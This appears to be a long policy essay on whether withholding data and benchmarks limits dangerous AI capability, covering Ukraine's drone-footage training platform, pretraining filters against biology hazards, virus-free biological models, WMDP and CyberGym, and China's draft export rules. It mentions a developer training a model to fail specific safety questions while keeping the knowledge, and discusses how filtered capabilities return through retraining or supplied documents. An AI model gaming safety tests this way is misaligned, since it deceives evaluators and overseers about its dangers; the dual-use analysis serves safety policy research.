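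Labelled images are much scarcer than raw footage. The defence ministry's training platform, Avengers Labs, is built on the 5 million annotated frames that British companies will soon use. Most come from DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to follow and direct the battle. OCHI's archive would yield about 7 billion frames at one frame a second. Peter Kant, whose American company Enabled Intelligence is preparing 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage for training, told DefenseScoop that such data is valuable only after this preparation, UNITED24 Media reports. Kant sells this work, but customers seem to agree with him, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency recently awarded his company a $708 million contract.

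Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has trained its own detector on the frames. According to the ministry's announcement, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the detector processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 percent of enemy targets in real time, by day and night. Other models trained on the frames steer a drone through the last part of its flight after an operator has chosen the target, or let it search an area and find targets itself. These are serious military capabilities, but the announcement gives no false-alarm rate and no score for a detector trained on other footage, so it is unknown how much this particular dataset added.

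A Ukrainian government resolution of March 12, 2026 set the terms of access to the platform. Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* explains that the resolution counts databases and AI models developed in the project as military goods. Most countries' export laws address the matter less directly. The ministry needs a permit from the state export control service to send these goods abroad. Approved users can train and test models on the platform, but they may not extract, copy or pass on the underlying images. Each agreement specifies where and for how long a company may use the platform, how the ministry will monitor that use, and who is liable for a breach. Ukrainian companies get their licences free. Companies with Russian owners or managers can't join, and neither can the defence authorities of Russia or of states under European Union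 arms restrictions.

The resolution forbids direct access to the ministry's databases, though press accounts have sometimes made the arrangement sound looser. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reported that allies have "direct access" to more than two million hours of combat video. Ukraine had also shared some combat data with allies before the platform opened to them, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, so the footage can travel by other routes too.

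Britain became the first foreign partner in September. The ministry anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Denmark followed on November 18. *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) says the Danish side can train its own models on the platform and use the results to develop defence products, again without direct access to the dataset.

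Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, called the country's battlefield data "priceless" in a 2025 Reuters interview and described it as one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations for support (Hunder, *Ukraine touts ‘priceless’ battlefield data as key to West’s support*). The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* calls it a "goldmine" and offers British researchers, universities and technology companies in return. Both were promoting a deal and neither named a price, so the governments' behaviour is better evidence of the data's value. Ukraine guards the images closely even though it is fighting for survival and needs allies' goodwill, and two allies accepted its conditions. More than 100 Ukrainian companies also train AI models on a separate military collection, the Brave1 Dataroom, according to Ukrinform's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies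 training AI models using Brave1 Dataroom data*.

It is too early to know what the allies will gain from the data. Janes reported in August that Britain was considering using the data for target identification and decision support. One of the first pilot projects instead uses Ukrainian data for a system that turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors for guarding military bases.

### Compared with chips and weights

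On its own, such a dataset provides less military capability than an advanced chip or a set of model weights. SIPRI describes training data as "not inherently enabling" because somebody has to prepare it, choose a learning method and train a model. To use the model, an army then has to fit it onto a drone with a suitable camera and processor, connect it to the controls, and test it against an enemy who jams signals and hides vehicles.

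But most of those other ingredients are easier to get than the images. The basic algorithms are usually open, and training needs very little computing power by the standards of language models. The French team could train a recognition model in a few hours, and restrictions on the most advanced chips would hardly affect work on that scale. For an army that already has drones and engineers, labelled images of the right targets may well be the scarcest ingredient, and comparing data with chips understates its importance in this narrow field.

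Opponents of controls are right, however, that data is easier to replace than chips. A country that can't get images of a T-72 can simulate the tank, photograph one on public display, or collect footage with its own drones. Russia doesn't need Ukraine's pictures of Russian tanks to recognise its own equipment, and it has presumably filmed a great deal of Ukraine's. States are most likely to lack substitutes if they haven't fought a recent war and haven't had access to the equipment of the army they expect to fight.

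Stolen weights are quicker to use than a stolen dataset, but less flexible. A thief can run a finished detector at once, but it is tied to the kinds of camera and target it was trained for. A dataset takes more work to use, but the thief can train a new detector for a different drone with it, or study which vehicles and disguises the images leave out. Ukraine's arrangement reflects some of this difference. Partners may use the models they train on the platform but can't take the images, so they get a working product but have to return to the platform to update it.

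How soon partners need new data depends on the target. The T-72 in MSTAR entered service in the 1970s, and armies still use it, whereas C-UAS Hub reports that drone designs on Ukraine's battlefields evolve about every six weeks. That figure is rough, and a new drone may look much like the old one on camera. But if it is approximately right, a stolen copy of the dataset would soon be out of date for aerial targets while remaining useful for tanks. The ministry continually adds new frames, which may be worth more than the existing archive for fast-changing targets. New frames are also easier to withhold, because Ukraine can close a partner's account but can't recall a file that has already been copied.

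## Does withholding dangerous data withhold dangerous capability?

Researchers don't know how much Ukraine's frames add to a detector, but they have measured what particular data contributes to a language model's abilities in dangerous biology and chemistry. They train two models from scratch, with the same design and the same amount of text. The first model trains on all the documents, and the second trains on a version in which harmless documents replace the hazardous ones. If the second model is worse at hazardous topics and no worse at anything else, the missing documents explain the difference.

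These experiments withhold data from a single model, whereas a publication rule or export ban is meant to withhold it from other people, who may find the same information elsewhere. An experiment can therefore show that a model needs a certain kind of data without showing that restricting the data would prevent others from developing the capability.

### Language models trained without hazardous text

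The most detailed public study is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strict filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list typical of papers on dangerous biology. This removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in a shorter final phase, including much harmless science. A lighter version used a second model to keep harmless documents in the final phase, and removed only 5 percent there. Even the filter that needed the most computation added less than 1 percent to the total.

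The team measured hazardous knowledge with part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark whose questions are close to dangerous biology but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the original questions right, so the team dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the four options.

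| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Lighter filter | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Hazard-related biology, options rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25% |
| General academic knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 25% |

The strict filter eliminated the model's entire advantage over guessing when the model rated each answer option separately, but only about two fifths of it when the options were presented together. Some of the remaining advantage is probably skill at multiple-choice tests. The team also added false biology documents to reduce the model's knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often went up. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

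The side effects were small. The average score on four general tests fell from 56.1 to 55.5 percent with the strict filter and rose to 57.9 percent with the lighter one. The team warns that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did a similar experiment at Anthropic. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, which they call a reduction of a third. They found no significant loss on general knowledge, prose or code. But the unfiltered model, which Anthropic describes only as medium-sized, scored so close to chance that the result is hardly any evidence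 about expert knowledge.

Chen and colleagues also found it hard to predict whether a filter will work. They tested several on documents written by a language model. The filter that did best on these needed too much compute to run on all the training text, so they ran another filter first and used the best one to check the documents the first one flagged. With this combination, the trained model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than with no filtering. The first filter worked better alone. The team thinks real documents may differ too much from the artificial ones.

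Large companies could repeat these comparisons on their best models, but they publish little. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies keep their training methods secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for a model with freely available weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies' documentation often omits how much data they removed, which makes their results hard to compare.

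### Do larger models need the missing text?

The language models in these experiments are small by the standards of 2026. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) warns that even a little hazardous text that slips through could be enough to give them a dangerous capability. Similarly, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could produce some basic French even though its training documents were in English and contained only occasional French phrases.

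Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that example and examine the effect of model size. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. They removed individual medical words and passages from the training data rather than whole documents.

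The largest model trained on filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When the filter removed whole documents rather than parts of them, the fraction was about 1/30. This handicap grew with model size under both methods. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology, and did no worse in more distant subjects.

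Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, despite the common worry that a model must know about a hazard to recognise and refuse requests about it. Models trained with individual passages removed did so about as reliably as unfiltered models, or more so. Models trained with whole documents removed also refused many ordinary questions.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend with virology in models of up to 5 billion weights. But they point out that larger filtered models still have more virology knowledge than smaller ones, even though they fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size. This makes the trend less reassuring, because a person who wants to do harm cares about what the model can do, and a large filtered model could well be more helpful than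 a small unfiltered one.

They also removed the labels from half of their training data and treated the unlabelled half as harmless, which is roughly what happens when a filter misses hazardous material. Filtering then worked much less well than the team's own method, which confines each hazardous subject to a part of the model that the developer can delete. A developer could keep the virology part for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else, which would restrict access to the ability without restricting the data. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, about the same research, says that the company hasn't used the method in its Claude models and that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

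Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because language models can sometimes combine hints from several documents to work out a fact that none of the training documents states. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an unsolved question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter has correctly approved.

### When the information comes back

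Filtering out dangerous data is harder to undo than teaching a finished model to suppress what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining on related text as models with the best of those other protections. They say this still isn't a large amount in absolute terms, and that someone able to retrain a model could continue at little extra cost.

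They expect obtaining good hazardous text to be a greater obstacle. As a rough guide, they cite the WMDP questions and document collections, which cost over $200,000 to make. That cost might stop a lone amateur, but not a state or a large company.

Filtering offers much less protection when someone gives the model a relevant document at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a layperson would find hard to answer unaided but trivial with a particular research abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Many AI products now search the web, so they can often find such documents themselves.

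The team replies that a user with a search tool could read the document, so the model would add little. This is convincing if the document plainly states the answer, as these abstracts did, but less so if the model can explain and combine dozens of papers that the user wouldn't understand.

The study's filtering also produced a new dataset, the removed documents, in which hazardous material is much more concentrated than in the original text. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, code and filtered training text but kept the removed documents private as a precaution. As with Ukraine's footage, sorting the material may have added much of its value, even if every document was already public.

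### Biological models without viruses

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences, which are written as strings of letters. A model can learn to predict missing or following letters much as a language model predicts words. Evolution tends to weed out harmful changes, so a mutation to which the model assigns a very low probability is more likely to damage the organism. The model can therefore estimate a mutation's effect even though nobody has labelled it.

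One such model is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a California nonprofit, developed with several partners. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the larger version has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The team left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data but kept viruses that infect bacteria.

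Because of the omission, Evo 2's predictions did not correlate with laboratory measurements of the effects of mutations in proteins from viruses that infect humans, though they matched measurements for bacterial and human proteins fairly well. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* adds that the model produced only random DNA when users asked for sequences of the omitted viruses.

ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, gives similar evidence. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2025) lists three sizes, from 1.4 billion to 98 billion weights. According to *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed data related to viruses and to some proteins on a government list of dangerous organisms and toxins for the version that anyone can download. That still left 2.78 billion natural proteins. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the removal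 noticeably worsened ESM3's results on virus benchmarks.

Some of Bloomfield's team retrained Evo 2 on sequences of viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting other such sequences that it hadn't seen, and at one task involving variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. This supports the view that the missing data had caused the model's weakness. But anyone can download Evo 2's weights and many viral sequences, so leaving out the data mostly protects against people who lack the skill or patience to retrain a model.

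Outsiders can check what went into Evo 2 because its makers published the training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, points out that outsiders can't easily judge what a model might gain from a private or state-controlled dataset.

### Why measurements are scarce

A viral sequence gives the order of the letters in the virus's genome, but not how easily the virus spreads or how ill it makes people. Those properties also depend on the host's cells and immune system. To learn to predict them reliably, a model would probably need many sequences paired with laboratory measurements.

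The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains why biology depends so heavily on such data. A chess program can create all the examples it needs by playing against itself, because the rules of chess are fully known. Nobody knows the rules of most of the biology in question. The French radar researchers could simulate thousands of images of a tank because they knew how radar pulses bounce off metal, but nobody has an equally good simulator for how a mutation changes an epidemic.

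The National Academies judged in 2025 that AI models had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease and spread. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the report, attributes this largely to missing data. Databases hold millions of viral sequences, but few come with detailed measurements of infectivity or of how the virus causes disease. Even for the COVID-19 virus, thorough measurements cover only a small fraction of the possible mutations. By contrast, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from about 200,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades and deposited in one standard archive.

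On this reasoning, a large new collection of measurements is an early sign that a new ability may follow. The committee still opposes broad restrictions and wants the government to fund more public biological data. It argues that nobody can know in advance which data points to remove so that a model can't predict greater virulence but can still predict that a virus used in a vaccine is harmless. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, which would hurt useful research.

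Evo 2 partly supports the committee's objection, because a vaccine researcher who studies human viruses gets little from a model trained without their genomes. The objection is weaker against the narrow upper tiers that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, though the measurements in those tiers are also useful for designing vaccines.

Models may not always need the measurements. Evo 2 learned a lot about mutations in bacteria and humans from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses survive and multiply without measurements.

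A harmless example from the Evo 2 study suggests that measurements still improve a model's predictions. Without special training, Evo 2 could predict which variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmful. The team then trained a small additional model on Evo 2's internal representations of variants with known effects, which gave the best results so far for variants whose effects doctors don't know. How easily a virus spreads should be harder to infer from sequences than whether a single gene still works, because spread depends on two organisms and their surroundings. Measurements may therefore matter even more for viruses, but nobody has published the comparison that would settle this.

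### Toxicity data and the 2022 demonstration

The most famous demonstration of dual-use AI in chemistry used data that drug makers need to protect patients. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had a program that proposed new drug molecules, and they used toxicity predictions to steer it away from harmful ones. For a conference in Switzerland on threats from new science, they had it search for toxic molecules instead.

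Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that a drug discovery program produced deadly designs in under six hours. According to Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, it produced thousands of designs at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX. The toxicity was only predicted, as the company didn't make the molecules. The researchers briefed the White House science office on the result, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

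Knowing which molecules are poisonous helps equally with avoiding them and with finding them. A company can't remove the dangerous examples from a toxicity dataset and keep the useful ones, because the most toxic molecules are the ones a drug maker most needs to recognise. Dangerous toxicity data is therefore even harder to separate out than hazardous text, where a filter can at least separate most weapons-related documents from the rest of chemistry.

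The demonstration didn't show that a lack of toxicity data is what stops would-be poisoners. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has plenty of such agents. A poisoner could use an existing nerve agent instead of a new one, so the uplift from the design alone may be close to zero. Somebody would also still have to make the substance. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* makes a similar point about AI-designed DNA, which people must physically produce and test before they know whether it has any practical use. Models have become far more capable since 2022 and can help with more than proposing molecules, but that is a reason to worry more about the models than about toxicity data.

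Urbina and colleagues also didn't compare their program with one trained on less toxicity data. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 made that sort of comparison for text and viral sequences, so they provide more evidence about data's contribution to capability.

### Which data is a real bottleneck

Lack of access to hazardous facts in ordinary text rarely limits anyone who can search for them. The same fact may appear in a paper, a lecture, a news report and an exam question, so restricting one dataset leaves the other copies available. Developers still have good reason to filter such facts out of training data, especially for models with freely available weights, because filtering takes few resources and makes misuse harder for people with few skills. They can do this when they train a model, without anyone banning the dataset.

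Biological models do badly without raw viral sequences, so leaving these out of the training data limits a particular model. But anyone able to retrain a model can find many of the sequences in public databases. Toxicity data is a poor candidate for restriction because medicine needs it and old poisons would remain available.

Withholding data is most likely to withhold capability when the data are new measurements that link changes in a pathogen to how it spreads, harms people or escapes immunity. Few such measurements exist, computers can't generate them from known rules, and producing them takes laboratories and expertise. Restricting them would do the most good before their first release, because a rival without them would have to repeat the experiments. Large, carefully sorted collections of hazardous text are the next best candidate, though anyone with enough time and money could assemble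 one from public sources.

The case for restricting the measurements is still based more on reasoning than on experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic tests in which researchers train models with and without particular datasets and record the effect. For the most worrying measurements, this would require training the model that the restriction is meant to prevent. Researchers may have to use harmless stand-ins instead, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine.

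## Can publishing a benchmark help someone do harm?

O'Brien and colleagues could measure what their filter removed only because a test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), was already online. But publishing such a test may also help someone do harm. A reader might learn something dangerous from its questions, and a developer might use its grader to train a model. A criminal might use its scores to choose a model, and its popularity might lead many researchers to work on a skill that would be better left undeveloped. Each case benefits different people, who have different alternatives to the benchmark.

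### Knowledge in the questions

Before *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), governments and AI companies tested models for hazardous knowledge but kept their tests private, so outside researchers who wanted to make models safer had no common way to measure progress. To give them one, Li, Pan and colleagues published 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which uses the benchmark, lists about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

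The team needed to test models for dangerous knowledge without teaching that knowledge to readers, so it asked about what surrounds each hazard, such as earlier steps, neighbouring topics and component parts. A test for safe-crackers could similarly ask how the wheels of a combination lock line up, but never how to open a particular safe. The team also carried out what amounted to its own publication review, in which it filtered the questions to remove sensitive information and aimed to avoid anything under export control.

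A person who reads the questions in WMDP gets thousands of unconnected facts in no useful order. A beginner would learn more from a textbook, and an expert would already know most of the facts. The questions would probably give either reader almost no help in doing harm.

The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025 with 322 questions, is a harder case. It asks about practical laboratory work, such as what probably went wrong in a failed virus experiment. People mostly learn this in the lab and seldom write it down. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and outscored 94 percent of the virologists. The test's makers did not publish the full set of questions, even though the test, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

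An answer key to this test would contain knowledge that many specialists lack, so it would be more useful to a misuser than WMDP's key. But the makers' own result suggests that a capable model could substitute for it. The key would answer only a few hundred fixed questions, whereas someone with a capable model can describe the experiment that failed and ask follow-up questions. Once public models outscore the experts, the key becomes much less useful for instruction. Its one remaining advantage is that someone can still use it when a model refuses to answer.

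The case for withholding is stronger for a related test in the same technical report, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. It covers similar laboratory skills, including isolating and genetically altering viruses, but only for organisms that biosecurity experts chose because of their potential use as weapons. Even if each answer is available somewhere, a verified collection about these organisms saves someone who wants to do harm the work of finding and checking the answers. O'Brien and colleagues had a similar reason to keep the documents they removed private.

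### A grader that can train a model

Some benchmarks include a grader that can mark new attempts indefinitely, unlike an answer key, which contains a fixed set of answers. One example is CyberGym, a public computer security benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2025. It has 1,507 tasks based on past flaws in 188 open-source software projects. In each task, the model receives the flawed program and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The grader runs that input on the flawed and repaired versions of the program, and the attempt succeeds if only the flawed version crashes.

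A developer could use CyberGym as a training environment, much like the simulated spreadsheet program, because no human needs to judge the result. The old flaws do little harm in themselves, since anyone who has updated the software is safe from them. But the skill can carry over to new flaws, and in CyberGym's tests the agents came across some that nobody had reported.

An amateur gains nothing from such a grader without the computing power and expertise to train a model on it. Those who could benefit are laboratories, well-funded criminal groups and states, and they could build their own. CyberGym is based on public records of flaws and repairs, which another competent team could use to build a similar grader. The published version saves that team some months and some money.

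Test ranges are more expensive to replace. A range is a simulated computer network, with machines, accounts and files, in which the model being tested has to break in and work its way to a target. The UK AI Security Institute uses ranges to test whether models can carry out a long attack rather than a single step. A copy of a good range would let a rival's model practise whole attacks. The tester can report how far each model got without sharing the network, so withholding the files causes fewer problems than withholding a benchmark that many groups need to run.

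Biology benchmarks are much less useful for this kind of training because a computer can't check whether a virus would grow in a dish the way it can check whether a program crashed. Training on the virology test would reward a model for matching a few hundred known answers, many of which it might memorise. The same is true of WMDP's cybersecurity questions, because they are multiple-choice. The danger from a grader therefore depends more on whether software can check for success than on how alarming the subject is.

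### Scores that guide a choice of model

Companies now publish scores on dangerous subjects when they release a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, includes the virology test. Someone planning an attack could read several such reports and pick the model that scores highest.

Benchmark scores help only misusers who can't judge models themselves, probably because they lack training in the subject. Without the scores, they would choose a model with a good general reputation. Models that lead general rankings also tend to do well in specialised subjects, so they would often choose the same model either way. The uplift from the scores is the difference between the two choices, which is likely to be small.

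An attacker also needs a model that will answer harmful requests. A test of ability doesn't show whether a model will, particularly if the developer switched off the safeguards to run it. A table of how often each model's refusals fail would help an attacker more than a table of virology scores. Ability scores matter more for models with freely available weights, because a skilled user can train the refusals away.

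Everyone else can also learn about the danger from the same scores. The 2025 paper on the virology test used its result to argue that governments should regulate this model capability under existing rules for dual-use biology. That argument would have been hard to make without publishing the result. A compromise would be to announce only whether a model exceeds a fixed level, such as the average expert's score. Officials would still be warned, and if ten models exceeded the level, an attacker wouldn't learn which was best.

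### A target for a whole field

Researchers like to work on problems with a score, because a higher number is easy to explain and to publish. WMDP was deliberately designed to use this preference to encourage work on unlearning, which means further training a finished model so that it no longer shows what it knows about a subject. In the usual experiment, which *Distinguishable Deletion* follows, a team applies its unlearning method to a small open model, then tests the model on WMDP and on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The WMDP score should fall, ideally to the level of guessing, while the MMLU score should stay where it was. Researchers were still competing on these two scores two years after WMDP's release.

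WMDP rewards developers for removing an ability from a model, whereas most benchmarks reward them for improving one. On CyberGym, for example, the model that triggers the most software flaws scores highest. Defenders can use that skill to find flaws before criminals do, but any method that raises the score is available to both.

Foreign militaries can benefit from the research that a public benchmark attracts, as with MSTAR's standard test for radar images. A state that wants progress on a problem can write a secret benchmark for its own laboratories, but it then loses the help of outside researchers.

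This pull on researchers may be a benchmark's largest effect on what models can do, and it is also the hardest to control. A ban on exporting the files wouldn't stop foreign researchers from reading the papers or taking up the problem. The benchmark's designers have more influence over which skills researchers pursue. For example, a cybersecurity benchmark could give points for repairing a flaw rather than exploiting it, though a model usually has to understand the flaw to do either.

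### Secrecy against misuse and secrecy against cheating

Test-makers withhold questions for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Some fear that a reader will learn something dangerous, while others only want to keep the questions out of training data so that scores aren't inflated. School mathematics problems can need to be withheld for the second reason, even though nobody could misuse them.

To prevent cheating, the maker has to keep the questions from developers only while the test is in use, and can then publish them and write new ones. A leak spoils the measurement but hurts nobody. Preventing misuse requires keeping dangerous material from everyone without a good reason to see it, for as long as it remains dangerous, and a leak can't be undone. There is some case for both kinds of secrecy with the virology test, while WMDP's makers tried to make the questions harmless enough to need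 neither.

Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but a company that wants to call its model safe would prefer a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge. It could cheat by training the model to fail the particular questions in WMDP while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. A public test is therefore useful for research on unlearning but is weak proof that a company's product is safe. To check a product's safety, the tester needs questions the company hasn't seen, even if the questions themselves are harmless.

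Export controls suit neither purpose very well, because companies at home can cheat and criminals at home can misuse the material.

### What secrecy costs

WMDP's faults provide the clearest example of how openness helps. Because the questions were public, O'Brien and colleagues could drop the ones that models were able to guess, for instance by picking the longest answer. If a company announces that its model scored 30 percent on a secret test, outsiders can't tell whether the questions were sound, whether the company tested the model fairly, or whether 30 percent is worrying.

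Models are also harder to compare when a test isn't public. The virology test had 322 questions when it came out, but the version in the *Beam Model Technical Report* has 279. Of these, 172 need images, so the Beam developers used the other 107 and warned readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test. The experts averaged 21.1 percent on the text-only questions, close to their original 22.1. Even so, o3's 43.8 percent and a new model's text-only score come from different sets of questions. With a public test, someone could run both models on the same set.

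The expert scores also need careful interpretation, because each virologist answered questions chosen to match their specialty, while a model answers all of them. That seems a fair way to test whether a model can replace a specialist, but the two percentages can't be compared like scores on an ordinary exam, where everyone answers the same questions.

Supporters of secrecy can reasonably reply that somebody other than the developer can hold the questions. A university, government institute or non-profit would run the test on each company's model under the same conditions and publish the scores. NIST already keeps questions secret in one of its evaluation programmes. Outsiders still wouldn't see the questions, but they would no longer have to trust the company selling the model.

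The company could still record the questions if the model runs on its servers. To prevent this, the tester needs either a contract that forbids recording or a separate copy of the model, which companies may be reluctant to hand over. Models with freely available weights are simpler to test because the tester can run them on its own machines. The people who rely on the result also have to trust the tester. An American agency might not accept a Chinese state laboratory's assurance about a Chinese model, and the reverse is at least as likely.

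A private tester can make its work easier to check without releasing anything dangerous. It can publish its method, the number of questions, the expert scores and a few harmless examples. It can also let a second vetted group look for faults like the long answers in WMDP. And it could run a set of models on both a public proxy, such as WMDP, and a private, more hazardous test. If the scores rise and fall together, outsiders can use the proxy with some confidence, but if they don't, a good WMDP score means less than people have assumed.

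### Rankings and scores in Chinese export law

Most of these arguments concern what to do with a benchmark's questions, but China has proposed using benchmark results to decide which models and agents need an export licence. Its commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), published a draft with the science ministry on October 16 and invited comments until November 15. The draft is part of a wider revision of the country's list of banned and restricted technologies.

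The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets at least one of three conditions. The first is training that used at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the abandoned American control on weights. The second is a size of at least two trillion parameters, or weights. The third is a capability that has "达到全球领先水平" (reached a globally leading level). Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that a note in the annex defines this as the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

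A ranking has an advantage over a fixed size. According to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), which reproduces the ministry's answers to journalists, officials intend to remove outdated technology from the list. A top-ten rule does some of this automatically. Once ten better models exist, a model no longer meets that condition, and foreign buyers probably have an alternative. The rule is a crude measure of foreign availability, but few export controls measure availability at all.

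The definition that Token Runner quotes doesn't name an evaluation, and the choice makes a large difference. Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one, publishes several rankings. In the week to November 22, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) shows no Chinese model in the overall top 20, with the highest, Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 22nd. But Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was 9th in the ranking for building web pages and 18th in the ranking for agents, so whether it meets the condition depends on which ranking an official uses.

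Small differences in score can also decide which models make the top ten. The models ranked 7th to 10th overall were two points apart, with margins of error of three to nine points. Anthropic had six of the top ten places and Google three, because the ranking lists different versions of a company's models separately. If officials counted only each company's best model, Kimi K3 would probably be in the top ten.

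Positions also change quickly. Qwen3.8-Max, another Alibaba model, entered the overall ranking in 5th place at the start of August with 1,496 points. Five weeks later, IT之家 reported it in 22nd place with 1,480. By late November its score had risen to 1,484, but it had dropped to 26th because newer models had overtaken it. A company could wait a few weeks for the condition to lapse. It could also export a model before the launch, since Arena ranks a model only once it has enough votes.

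For many of the largest models, though, waiting would achieve nothing. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) puts both Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 above the draft's limit of two trillion parameters, so their private technology would need a licence at any rank. The ranking matters for smaller models that perform unusually well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is under the limit but in the global top ten by 荣's account. It still would not need a licence, because DeepSeek has already published its weights and the draft exempts technology in the public domain.

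That exemption gives companies a reason to publish. A company might need a full licence to transfer a top-ten model privately to one foreign customer, while the ministry promises an automatic licence for releasing the same model to everyone as open source. The American exemption for published information has the same odd result.

Companies may also try to look weaker than they are. One that plans to license its technology abroad could enter an inferior version in the rankings or stay out of them. But a high rank attracts customers, and the draft doesn't restrict selling access to a model over the internet, so a company that only sells access has no reason to hide its best work.

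The list of thresholds is longer for agents. The restriction applies to an agent that meets all the conditions in any one row of this table, which is based on 荣's account.

| Ability | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy, and completes 90% of the steps |
| Teamwork | Runs at least 60 agents at once, in no more than twice a single agent's time, with 85% consistency |
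| Using tools | Supports at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time when combining three or more |
| Fast decisions | Plans at least 20 steps deep or runs 10 agents, controls at least 10 units with a delay of 200 milliseconds or less, and beats 90% of humans on a "standard game benchmark" |

The draft would also ban exports of any agent that reaches the same thresholds and is mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. 荣 expects the last row to affect Chinese companies whose programs already beat professional players at fast strategy games. They could still sell the games, but officials would review exports of the decision-making software behind them.

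The ministry's technical indicators give companies a less clear boundary than it suggests. The counts are fairly clear, though a seller could support 199 tools and leave the buyer to add another. The percentages are not clear at all without a named test, because an agent might complete 90 percent of the steps in booking a trip and 20 percent of those in running a factory. A company that wants to avoid the restriction can therefore measure its agent on harder tasks. While the draft is pending, the ministry already leaves exporters to judge whether they need to register a transfer.

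Officials could fix part of this by naming the tests and having an independent laboratory run hidden versions on the exact model a company wants to export. They would have to update the tests as models improve and guard against companies that train a model to score badly. A more lasting problem is that a legal penalty for high scores gives developers a reason to run fewer public tests or publish fewer results. Safety researchers rely on those results to learn what models can do.

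## What does genomics show about restricting data?

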